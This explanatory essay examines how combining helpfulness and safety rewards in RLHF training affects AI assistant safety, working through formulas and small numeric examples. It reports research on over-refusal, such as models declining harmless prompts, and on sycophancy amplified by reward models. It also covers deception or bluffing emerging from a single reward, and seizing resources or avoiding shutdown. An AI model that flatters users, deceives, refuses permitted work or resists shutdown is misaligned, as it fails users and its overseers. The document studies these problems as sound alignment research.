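# One Dominant Reward or a Weighted Sum: How Reward Combination Affects the Safety of AI Assistants

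## Background: training an assistant on one reward or several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of turning a language model, which on its own only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences by giving each response a score. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. This score is called the reward. The developer can have it measure one thing, such as helpfulness or success at a task, in which case any change in safety is a side effect. The developer can also make it a weighted sum, multiplying several scores, typically one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, by fixed numbers and adding the results. Both designs use the same training procedure, and much of the argument over which produces fewer safety failures depends on how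 that procedure works.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate good example answers. The resulting starting model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and labellers mark the one they prefer. Labellers may be people or another AI system, and their instructions vary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful one in another.

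From these comparisons the developer fits a reward model, often a copy of the starting model with one extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that labellers choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The developer fits the reward model by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the labeller chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Adding 10 to the score of every response to a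 given prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. A developer who wants to put a limit on a score from a model fitted this way therefore can't treat zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

In the last phase the language model becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training changes those probabilities to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

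Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy has not moved from the starting model, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model rarely gave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how heavily that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy in small steps. It samples responses from the policy, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty, changes the policy's parameters so that responses with higher totals become more likely,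 and repeats.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A response's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives this formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. This gives log(π/π₀) = r/β plus a constant, which is −log Z(x) for every response to the prompt. Because the objective is strictly concave, this is the only maximum.

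The trained model's behavior depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model gives a careful answer 90% of the time and a reckless one 10% of the time, and the reckless answer scores one point higher. The reckless answer's probability rises to 23% with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.25, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses that the starting model could produce. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero because the formula multiplies starting probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

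Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), targets the same optimum.

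Real training runs only approximate that optimum. Bai and colleagues set their KL coefficient at 0.001 and thought the KL penalty might have been unnecessary. With a coefficient that small, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring responses, but the policy that training actually produces depends a good deal on when the developer stops. The danger is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a learned score after the score has stopped tracking the quality its designers wanted.

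### Helpfulness, harmlessness and two kinds of failure

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) offered working definitions for three criteria, which were that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, asks for details it lacks, and redirects a user whose request rests on a misunderstanding. A harmless assistant does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care where its advice may have serious consequences. They expected the criteria to conflict and thought the best behaviour would be a compromise between them.

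Helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict on most requests, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), describes one where they do. A user asks for the electrical values needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge reliably from a distance. A technician preparing a fireworks display could need them, and so could someone building a bomb. A labeller choosing the more helpful response will pick the one with the complete figures, while a labeller choosing the less harmful one will pick the refusal. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, gave the figures when a user asked in technical language and refused when a user asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

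Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict on low-stakes requests. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request for an email address. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored a refusal higher than an informative answer, apparently treating the request as a breach of privacy. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the informative answer higher. A third model, trained on both, also scored the informative answer higher, but gave it a lower score than the helpfulness model did.

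An assistant can make two kinds of error on such requests. A safety failure can be harmful compliance (giving the bomb-builder the figures), deception, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear), or unsafe action, such as deleting files without permission. Over-refusal is declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none, but it complied with more of the unsafe prompts in the contrast set than any other model tested.

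Over-refusal must be measured separately because the usual safety measures cannot detect it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier built to spot harmful content will correctly label a needless refusal "safe", so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Developers now report safety and over-refusal rates separately, and the two do not always improve together. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that on cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Definitions of refusal still differ in borderline cases, so the same answer can raise the over-refusal rate in one study and the helpfulness score in another. Röttger and colleagues counted a response that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, whereas OpenAI's training gives credit for good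 alternatives as a form of indirect help.

### One dominant reward or a weighted sum

Write h for a response's helpfulness score and s for its safety score, higher being better for both. Training on a dominant reward maximises one score alone, for instance

R = h

and safety changes only as far as training on h happens to move it. Training on a weighted sum maximises

R = w₁h + w₂s

with weights that the developer fixes in advance. The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate: it sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. Setting w₂ to zero turns the sum back into a dominant reward, so on paper the designs are points on one scale, and experimenters often train policies at several points along it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, compares a policy trained on the helpfulness score alone, another trained on the safety score alone, and a method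 that starts with weights of one half each and adjusts the balance as it goes. Each single-score policy did best on its own measure and poorly on the other.

The choice of weights affects individual answers. In one example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the prompt asked for sexually explicit and harmful content. A model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused. A model trained with equal weights also declined to write the explicit material but offered a milder romantic scene, which the paper describes as still carrying some risk.

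A single dominant reward can be narrow or broad. A narrow reward depends on one fact. For example, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it does not. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on human preference and training on verifiable correctness share one objective and differ only in where the reward r comes from. But a correctness reward gives safe and unsafe solutions the same score if both are correct.

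A broad reward is based on an overall judgement of which response is better, and whoever judges may consider safety without giving it an explicit weight. Askell and colleagues already included safety in their definition of helpfulness, under which the assistant should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Anthropic's researchers also told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, so the helpfulness score partly reflected honesty. A policy trained on such a reward therefore pursues several objectives through a single score. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the implicit weights, which may shift from one labeller or prompt to the next. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately because they thought the tension between the two confused labellers.

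### Where the mixing happens

A developer can mix objectives by weighting their scores, or can do it earlier or later. The earliest place to mix them is the comparison data, where a single reward model learns from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and gives one score. The proportions of the two kinds of data then serve as the weights. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic trained "helpful" models on helpfulness comparisons only and "HH" models on both kinds. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) adjusts such a mixture by giving some examples more weight in the training loss or by sampling them more often.

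Mixing the objectives in the scores requires a separate reward model for each one. The developer can then inspect h and s for any response, change the weights without collecting new comparisons, or combine the scores by a rule other than addition. Only this arrangement includes the weights as explicit numbers in the reward, although a score's effective weight (its actual influence on the training update) may differ from the number in the formula.

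The latest point at which a developer can combine objectives is after training, by averaging the parameters of specialist models, each trained on one objective, in the hope that the result will behave like a model trained on all of them. Tests so far give this limited support. In the *AutoMixAlign* experiments, training a specialist on general-quality comparisons raised its score on a helpfulness test from 8.6% to 17.6% but lowered its score on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, from 51.6% to 36.1%. A safety specialist got a perfect ToxiGen score but became less helpful. Averaging models brought only modest gains on the helpfulness tests. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reported somewhat better results from merging models already trained at different weights. Merging came closer overall than the alternatives to the target balance of helpfulness and harm, but it fell well short of a directly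 trained model when the target put nine-tenths of the weight on helpfulness. Those results come from a single training run per setting.

### One risky request, three answers

In a small example, we can work out by hand which answer each reward rule would select. The policy receives a risky request like the one about the pyrotechnic charge and chooses among three answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1, as in OpenAI's scheme. There, a safety score of 1 means the answer fully complies with the content policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean a borderline or minor violation. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trained reward model.

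| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A: the full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: a bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C: a partial answer without the most dangerous detail | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Answer C is less helpful because it leaves out the figures, and it is not fully safe because even general guidance on a dangerous subject gives a malicious user some help.

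## Theory: what happens to objectives that are not rewarded

Training on helpfulness alone pushes the policy towards answer A, the full harmful answer, because the reward does not include the safety score. But on some requests the most helpful answer is also the safest, and training on helpfulness then improves both. Several bodies of theory, some older than language models, help predict whether safety will rise or fall, and by how much.

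### The case for a single reward

*Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), makes the most ambitious case for a single reward. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it cached them and mislead other animals about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to understand utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less of it. Designers would not have to reward each ability separately or work out how to fit the abilities together, because they all serve the same goal.

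The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing it and 0 at every earlier step. Earlier researchers had given openings, tactics and endgames separate objectives and had struggled to combine them. From its single reward, AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead.

A defender of single-reward assistants could extend the argument to safety. Silver and colleagues allow the reward to come from people, for example through thumbs-up ratings or later questionnaires. An assistant that maximised its users' satisfaction months afterwards would have to avoid advice that injured them or lost them money, so it would learn some caution without any safety score. But this works only for harms that eventually lower the reward. If the assistant gives a bomb-builder the figures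 he asks for, he is satisfied, and the reward does not reflect the harm to his victims because they do not fill in the questionnaire.

The hypothesis also concerns only which abilities an agent will develop, not how it will use them. Silver and colleagues think that many different rewards could produce intelligence, even one as simple as +1 for each round pebble collected. To collect more pebbles, the agent might learn to navigate to beaches, persuade people to help and build a corporation. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources. Its more ordinary example is software agents that trade homeowners' green energy. They might earn more by submitting bluff bids, which would be unacceptable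 even if it were optimal for the reward. Silver and colleagues list bluffing and hiding information among the social skills that an environment may call for, so their hypothesis implies that a single reward can produce deception just as it can produce perception or memory.

Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give the agent a vector of rewards, with one number per objective, and to keep those numbers separate while it learns. The agent computes a set of policies for different trade-offs, and an overseer selects one, reviews the results and adjusts the choice. Changing priorities then does not necessarily require retraining, and after an accident the overseer can see which trade-off the agent was making. They concede that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives for food, water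 and company, but they consider it more practical to design the objectives explicitly.

This debate does not settle the choice between a dominant reward and a weighted sum, because Silver and colleagues allow their single reward to represent "weighted combinations of objectives". An assistant trained on helpfulness plus harmlessness also maximises one number. Vamplew and colleagues object to both designs because both reduce all objectives to a single number before learning starts. They argue that a linear weighting cannot reach some possible trade-offs, and that a single number cannot represent a strict priority, such as ranking even the smallest gain in safety above any gain in helpfulness. To compare the two designs, we need to know how each affects safety during training.

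### The covariance rule

For the KL-penalised training that developers use, the effect on an unrewarded objective has an exact formula. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker KL penalty and stronger pressure towards high scores. In this notation, the optimal policy for a single prompt is

π_η(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z(η)

Average safety under this policy is S(η) = Σ π_η(y) s(y), summing over all responses. To find how it changes with η, take the logarithm of the policy, which is log π₀(y) + η r(y) − log Z(η), and differentiate. The first term does not depend on η, the second gives r(y), and the derivative of log Z(η) is the average reward under the current policy, E_η[r]. Hence

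dπ_η(y)/dη = π_η(y) × (r(y) − E_η[r])

A response gains probability when its reward is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by s(y) and summing gives

dS/dη = E_η[r s] − E_η[r] E_η[s] = Cov_η(r, s)

Safety therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and safety across the policy's current responses. More training pressure lowers safety if higher-scoring responses tend to be less safe, and raises it if they tend to be safer, even though safety itself is not rewarded.

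Suppose the policy starts by giving answers A, B and C with equal probability, and the reward is helpfulness alone (r = h). Average helpfulness is 0.5, average safety is 0.517, and the average of their product is 0.107, so their covariance is 0.107 − 0.5 × 0.517, or about −0.15. Average safety falls to 0.36 at η = 1 and to 0.04 at η = 5, where the policy gives answer A 94% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for two other requests, again with made-up scores and equal starting probabilities. In the first, the user asks a harmless question, and a full answer is almost as safe as a refusal. In the second, the user asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and they are not. The most helpful answer is a clear warning, and the least helpful wrongly tells the user to mix them.

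| Request | Helpfulness and safety of the three answers | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Risky request | (1.0, 0), (0.1, 1.0), (0.4, 0.55) | −0.15 |
| Harmless question | (1.0, 0.99), (0.1, 1.0), (0.4, 1.0) | −0.002 |
| Mixing cleaning products | (1.0, 1.0), (0.1, 0), (0.4, 0.7) | +0.14 |

On the harmless question, training on helpfulness makes refusals rarer and barely reduces safety, which is what a developer worried about over-refusal wants. The overall change in safety depends on the mixture of requests. If one request in twenty is risky and the rest are harmless, the average covariance is only about −0.009, so average safety across all requests would barely change even as the assistant became much less safe on the risky ones.

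The same rule shows what a safety term adds. With R = w₁h + w₂s, the rate of change becomes

dS/dη = w₁ Cov_η(h, s) + w₂ Var_η(s)

As long as the policy still gives answers that differ in safety, the variance is positive and the second term pushes safety up, though it may be too small to outweigh the first term. On the risky request, the variance of s is about 0.17, so equal weights of one half give a starting rate of +0.008. Safety rises slightly at first, but a slightly smaller safety weight would make it fall.

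### Why the direction can reverse

The covariance in the formula is taken under the current policy, which changes during training, so safety can improve at first and then get worse even if the reward stays the same. Suppose the starting model gives a careful answer 90% of the time, with a score of 0.5, a clumsy unsafe answer 9% of the time, with a score of 0, and a polished unsafe answer 1% of the time, with a score of 1. Unsafe answers score worse on average, so weak training reduces their share from 10% to about 6% at η = 2. Stronger training increasingly favors the polished unsafe answer because it has the highest score, and the unsafe share rises to 13% at η = 5 and 62% at η = 10. A developer who tested only at η = 2 would conclude that helpfulness training had made the model safer.

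Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version of the covariance rule that covers the whole change from the starting model. The change in any measured behaviour equals its covariance with exp(ηr) under the starting model, divided by Z(η). As η grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few rare ones can reverse the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. For a behaviour that a response either has or lacks, the formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. A model that almost never agrees with a false claim therefore has little agreement for training to amplify, unless the agreeing responses score very highly.

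Shapira and colleagues applied the result to sycophancy. For questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled N responses from a starting model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This experiment selected among responses and did not train a policy, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real training run. They did, however, find that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model.

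They also asked for the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model, the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy comes from subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing response, with

λ = max(0, (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. The penalty is zero if training without it would not increase agreement. The formula applies to any behaviour that a response either has or lacks. In the example with the polished unsafe answer, no penalty is needed at η = 2, while at η = 10 a penalty of 0.27 on unsafe answers keeps their share at 10%.

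The smallest change to a dominant reward that protects a neglected objective is to add a term for that objective, which again gives a weighted sum. The term's weight depends on how strongly one trains. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty for agreement but did not test it, and it needs a detector that can recognise agreement reliably. They warn that agreement is often implicit and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

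### Employees with several tasks

Economists met the same problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents thought they would drop whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed wage.

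In their model a worker chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task. The employer gains B(t), the worker bears a personal cost C(t), and the employer sees only noisy measures of performance with average μ(t). Pay is a fixed amount plus α times the measures, where α lists the rate for each one. The employer's problem is to

maximise B(t) − C(t) − ½ρ αᵀΣα

subject to: t maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t)

Here ρ measures the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the errors in the measures, so αᵀΣα is the variance of the worker's pay. The difficulty is in the second line, where the worker responds to αᵀμ(t), the performance that the scheme pays for, and B(t) does not appear in the worker's choice.

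A simple cost function shows how paying for one task affects another. Let t₁ be effort on test preparation, which earns α per unit, and t₂ effort on teaching curiosity, which earns nothing but gives the teacher a satisfaction worth 1 per unit. Let the cost of effort be ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c t₁t₂, with c between −1 and 1. The teacher's best choice, as long as both efforts are positive, has

t₂ = (1 − cα) / (1 − c²)

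When c is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring, so a higher α reduces t₂, the effort on curiosity. With c = 0.5, raising α from 1 to 2 triples the effort on test preparation and reduces the effort on curiosity from 0.67 to zero. When c is negative, the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. With c = −0.5, the same rise in pay increases the effort on curiosity from 2 to 2.67, although the school still pays nothing for it.

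Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrated on tasks that compete for a worker's attention. They found that the harder one task is to measure, the less an employer should pay for performance on the tasks that compete with it, and that in some cases a fixed wage is best. They also considered giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. When performance is hard to assess, an employer can also restrict what workers may do instead of using incentives.

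The model applies only in part to an assistant, which has no limited effort to divide among tasks and no dislike of risky pay. Instead, its possible responses compete for probability, since training can make answer A more likely only by making B or C less likely. The covariance of helpfulness and safety then takes the place of c, with the opposite sign. The objectives compete when the covariance is negative and are complements when it is positive. The advice about weak incentives also applies. A developer who can measure helpfulness well but safety badly has a reason to train less hard on helpfulness, by raising β or stopping early, even if the helpfulness score is still rising.

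### When a missing objective becomes arbitrarily costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a much more pessimistic result. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each one. A robot's reward depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

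If the robot's optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could get more reward by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The main theorem is that optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually drives the person's total utility below any given level. This holds if a missing attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

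Their example is a system that recommends online content, whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. The designer's utility rises at first, levels off and then falls as the system diverts attention from diversity and well-being. They tried every other pair of attributes as the reward, and each one eventually produced a loss in utility.

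The theorem also applies to weighted sums. A reward for helpfulness and harmlessness covers only two of the attributes users care about, and leaves out others such as honesty and privacy. Adding the harmlessness score protects harmlessness, but the theorem still applies to every attribute that remains unrewarded. It therefore gives no reason to think that adding a second score makes an unsafe reward safe.

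The theorem applies to a real assistant only to the extent that the theorem's assumptions hold. The assumption of an incomplete reward clearly holds, but the assumption of shared resources holds only for some requests. Helpfulness and safety compete on the request about the pyrotechnic charge. In the cleaning-product example, the best answer scores highest on both, so no amount of training on helpfulness would lower safety there. A partly trained policy may also give many answers that are poor in every respect, and replacing those can improve both scores.

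The assumption of unlimited optimisation fails when the KL penalty is strong. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can make no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start, where β is the penalty coefficient. This limit is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. It would be too high to matter in practice with a coefficient as small as the 0.001 that Anthropic's researchers used in 2022.

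A standard result known as Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average safety directly. For a safety score between 0 and 1,

change in average safety ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2)

In the three-answer example at η = 1, the KL divergence is 0.07, so safety can change by at most 0.19, and it falls by 0.15. Once the divergence reaches 2, the limit is 1, so it no longer restricts how much safety can change. A strong KL penalty therefore protects unrewarded objectives by preventing the policy from changing much, but this also prevents changes that would make it more helpful.

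The claim that utility falls without limit also needs qualifying. A safety score with a minimum of 0 can record only a limited amount of damage, even though the harm from a dangerous answer or a destructive action has no such limit. The theorem is best read as a warning about where heavy optimisation of an incomplete reward tends to lead. A developer who uses a moderate KL penalty should expect the milder effects described by the covariance rule.

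Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute missing from the reward at its starting level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain in utility. They admit that this is hard when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown. In the second, a person repeatedly updates the reward to cover the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot might waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. Developers who retrain an assistant after finding a new kind of failure follow a rough version of the second remedy.

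### Charging for side effects

The idea of leaving everything else as it was has its own line of research, mostly on simulated robots. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot whose task is to move a box across a room and which knocks over a vase on the way, because its reward does not mention vases. Nobody could list every object that a robot should leave intact. They suggested, among other approaches, a general charge for changing the environment:

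R = task reward − λ × impact

This is also a weighted sum, but its second term stands in for all the objectives that the designer forgot. Most later work concerns how to measure impact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the likely states of the world with those that would have followed if the agent had not existed.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures impact by the options that an action closes off. It compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state now with how easily it could have reached that state from a baseline state, and penalizes only reductions. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving the vase is small, because the agent can move it back. If the baseline is the state in which the task began, the agent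 has a reason to undo changes that other people make. A stepwise baseline avoids this by using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, gives the agent a set of additional goals that it does not pursue. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve that goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is based on

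Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies whether the agent becomes more or less able to achieve these goals. Seizing resources or avoiding shutdown would make many goals easier to reach and would therefore incur a large penalty.

These penalties suit an assistant that acts on a computer better than one that only answers questions. Deleting files that have no backup removes options, and relative reachability measures that kind of loss. A written answer about explosives changes almost nothing by itself, and the harm comes later, when somebody uses it. Penalties that treat doing nothing as harmless also give refusal the lowest penalty, so a high λ would encourage over-refusal. The KL penalty in ordinary training is similar to these methods because it penalizes departures from a baseline. But it measures the departure in response probabilities and penalizes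 a given departure equally whether the new responses are safer or more dangerous.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein ranked the objectives instead of using the weight λ. Their agent first finds the best result it could achieve on its task. It then reduces side effects as far as it can without falling more than a fixed amount, called the slack, below that result. If the task is helpfulness, the best possible score among the three answers is 1.0. A slack of 0.5 allows only answer A, a slack of 0.6 also allows the partial answer C, and a slack of 0.9 also allows the refusal. A developer who ranked safety first would start from the refusal, which has a safety score of 1.0, and would need a slack of at least 0.45 to allow the partial answer.

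## Theory: what a fixed weighted sum can and cannot select

Adding a safety score to the reward gives safety some protection, but a developer could also combine the scores in other ways. The best-known argument for adding them comes from welfare economics. The economist Abram Bergson had let social welfare be any function of people's circumstances, and each theorist could choose its form according to personal values. In 1955, John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* showed that if certain premises about choice under risk hold, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

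### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. Society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

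Mongin (1994) states the conclusion that society's utility equals Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where uᵢ is the utility of person i. The premises do not determine the weights aᵢ, which can even be negative. To guarantee positive weights, we need a stronger third premise, under which society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody considers it worse.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result from gambles over fruit for two people, Ann and Bob. Their steps also work for an assistant if helpfulness takes Ann's place and safety takes Bob's. Let V(h, s) be the overall value of a response, with V(0, 0) = 0, and compare two coin flips. The first gives a response with scores (h, s) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (h, 0) on heads and (0, s) on tails. Both offer an even chance of h or 0 on helpfulness and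 an even chance of s or 0 on safety, so by the third premise they are equally good. By the second premise, each is worth the average of its outcomes. Therefore ½V(h, s) = ½V(h, 0) + ½V(0, s), or

V(h, s) = V(h, 0) + V(0, s)

By the first premise, a guaranteed helpfulness score of h is worth as much as a probability h of scoring 1 and a probability 1 − h of scoring 0, so V(h, 0) = h × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, s) = s × V(0, 1). If we write w₁ for V(1, 0) and w₂ for V(0, 1), the overall value is w₁h + w₂s.

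The third premise is questionable for an assistant. If h and s are both 1, the first coin flip gives either an ideal answer or one that is both useless and dangerous, and the second gives either working bomb instructions or a safe refusal. The premise requires a developer to consider the two flips equally good. But working instructions do more damage than garbled ones, so helpfulness can make a dangerous answer worse, whereas in a weighted sum it always raises the score. The premise is more plausible if the safety score already reflects how usable the dangerous content is.

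The first premise is also doubtful for learned scores. Developers fit reward models to choices between definite responses, not between gambles, so nothing ensures that a guaranteed score of 0.5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 1. Philosophers commonly make a similar objection to the original theorem, that utilities inferred from choices under risk may not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer the economist Amartya Sen, who thought the theorem had little relevance to ethics. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. A developer who relies on the theorem must similarly assume that the scores already measure helpfulness and safety on the right scale.

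### Efficient policies

A second argument for the sum does not depend on a premise about society. An option is Pareto efficient if no other option is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A developer who cares only about these scores has no reason to choose an inefficient option. If we compare only single answers to the risky request, the full harmful answer A (1.0, 0), the refusal B (0.1, 1.0) and the partial answer C (0.4, 0.55) are all efficient.

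A policy can also randomise. If it gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its average helpfulness is 0.1 + 0.9p and its average safety is 1 − p, so its average scores lie on the straight line between A and B. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for policies that act over many steps, mixing two policies also mixes their average returns in the same proportions. The average scores that randomised policies can attain therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole line between any two of its points. Here the set is a triangle with corners at A, B and C.

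Because the attainable set is convex, every efficient pair of averages is optimal for some weights. Suppose P is an efficient pair on a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The pairs that beat P on both scores lie above and to the right of it, and no policy can attain any of them. This region and the attainable set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line through P separates them. For some non-negative weights, w₁h + w₂s is constant along that line, and no attainable pair has a higher total. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives the general result that, with randomised policies, the efficient policies are exactly those that are optimal for some weighting.

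Randomising also makes answer C inefficient. A policy that gives A one time in three and B otherwise has an average helpfulness of 0.4, the same as C, and an average safety of 0.67, compared with 0.55 for C. If only averages matter, a developer loses nothing by using a rule that never selects C.

### The weighted sum on the risky request

Let the reward be h + w·s, with the weight on helpfulness fixed at 1. Answer A then scores 1, B scores 0.1 + w, and C scores 0.4 + 0.55w. A has the highest reward when w is below 0.9, and B does when w is above 0.9. C beats A only if w is greater than 1.09 and beats B only if w is less than 0.67, so no weight gives C the highest reward. At w = 0.9, A and B both score 1 and C scores 0.895.

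C loses because it lies below the line between A and B. If its safety score were 0.8, it would have the highest reward for every w from 0.75 to 1.5. C rises above the line once its safety score exceeds 0.67, so whether any weight can produce partial answers depends on how generously the developer scores them for safety.

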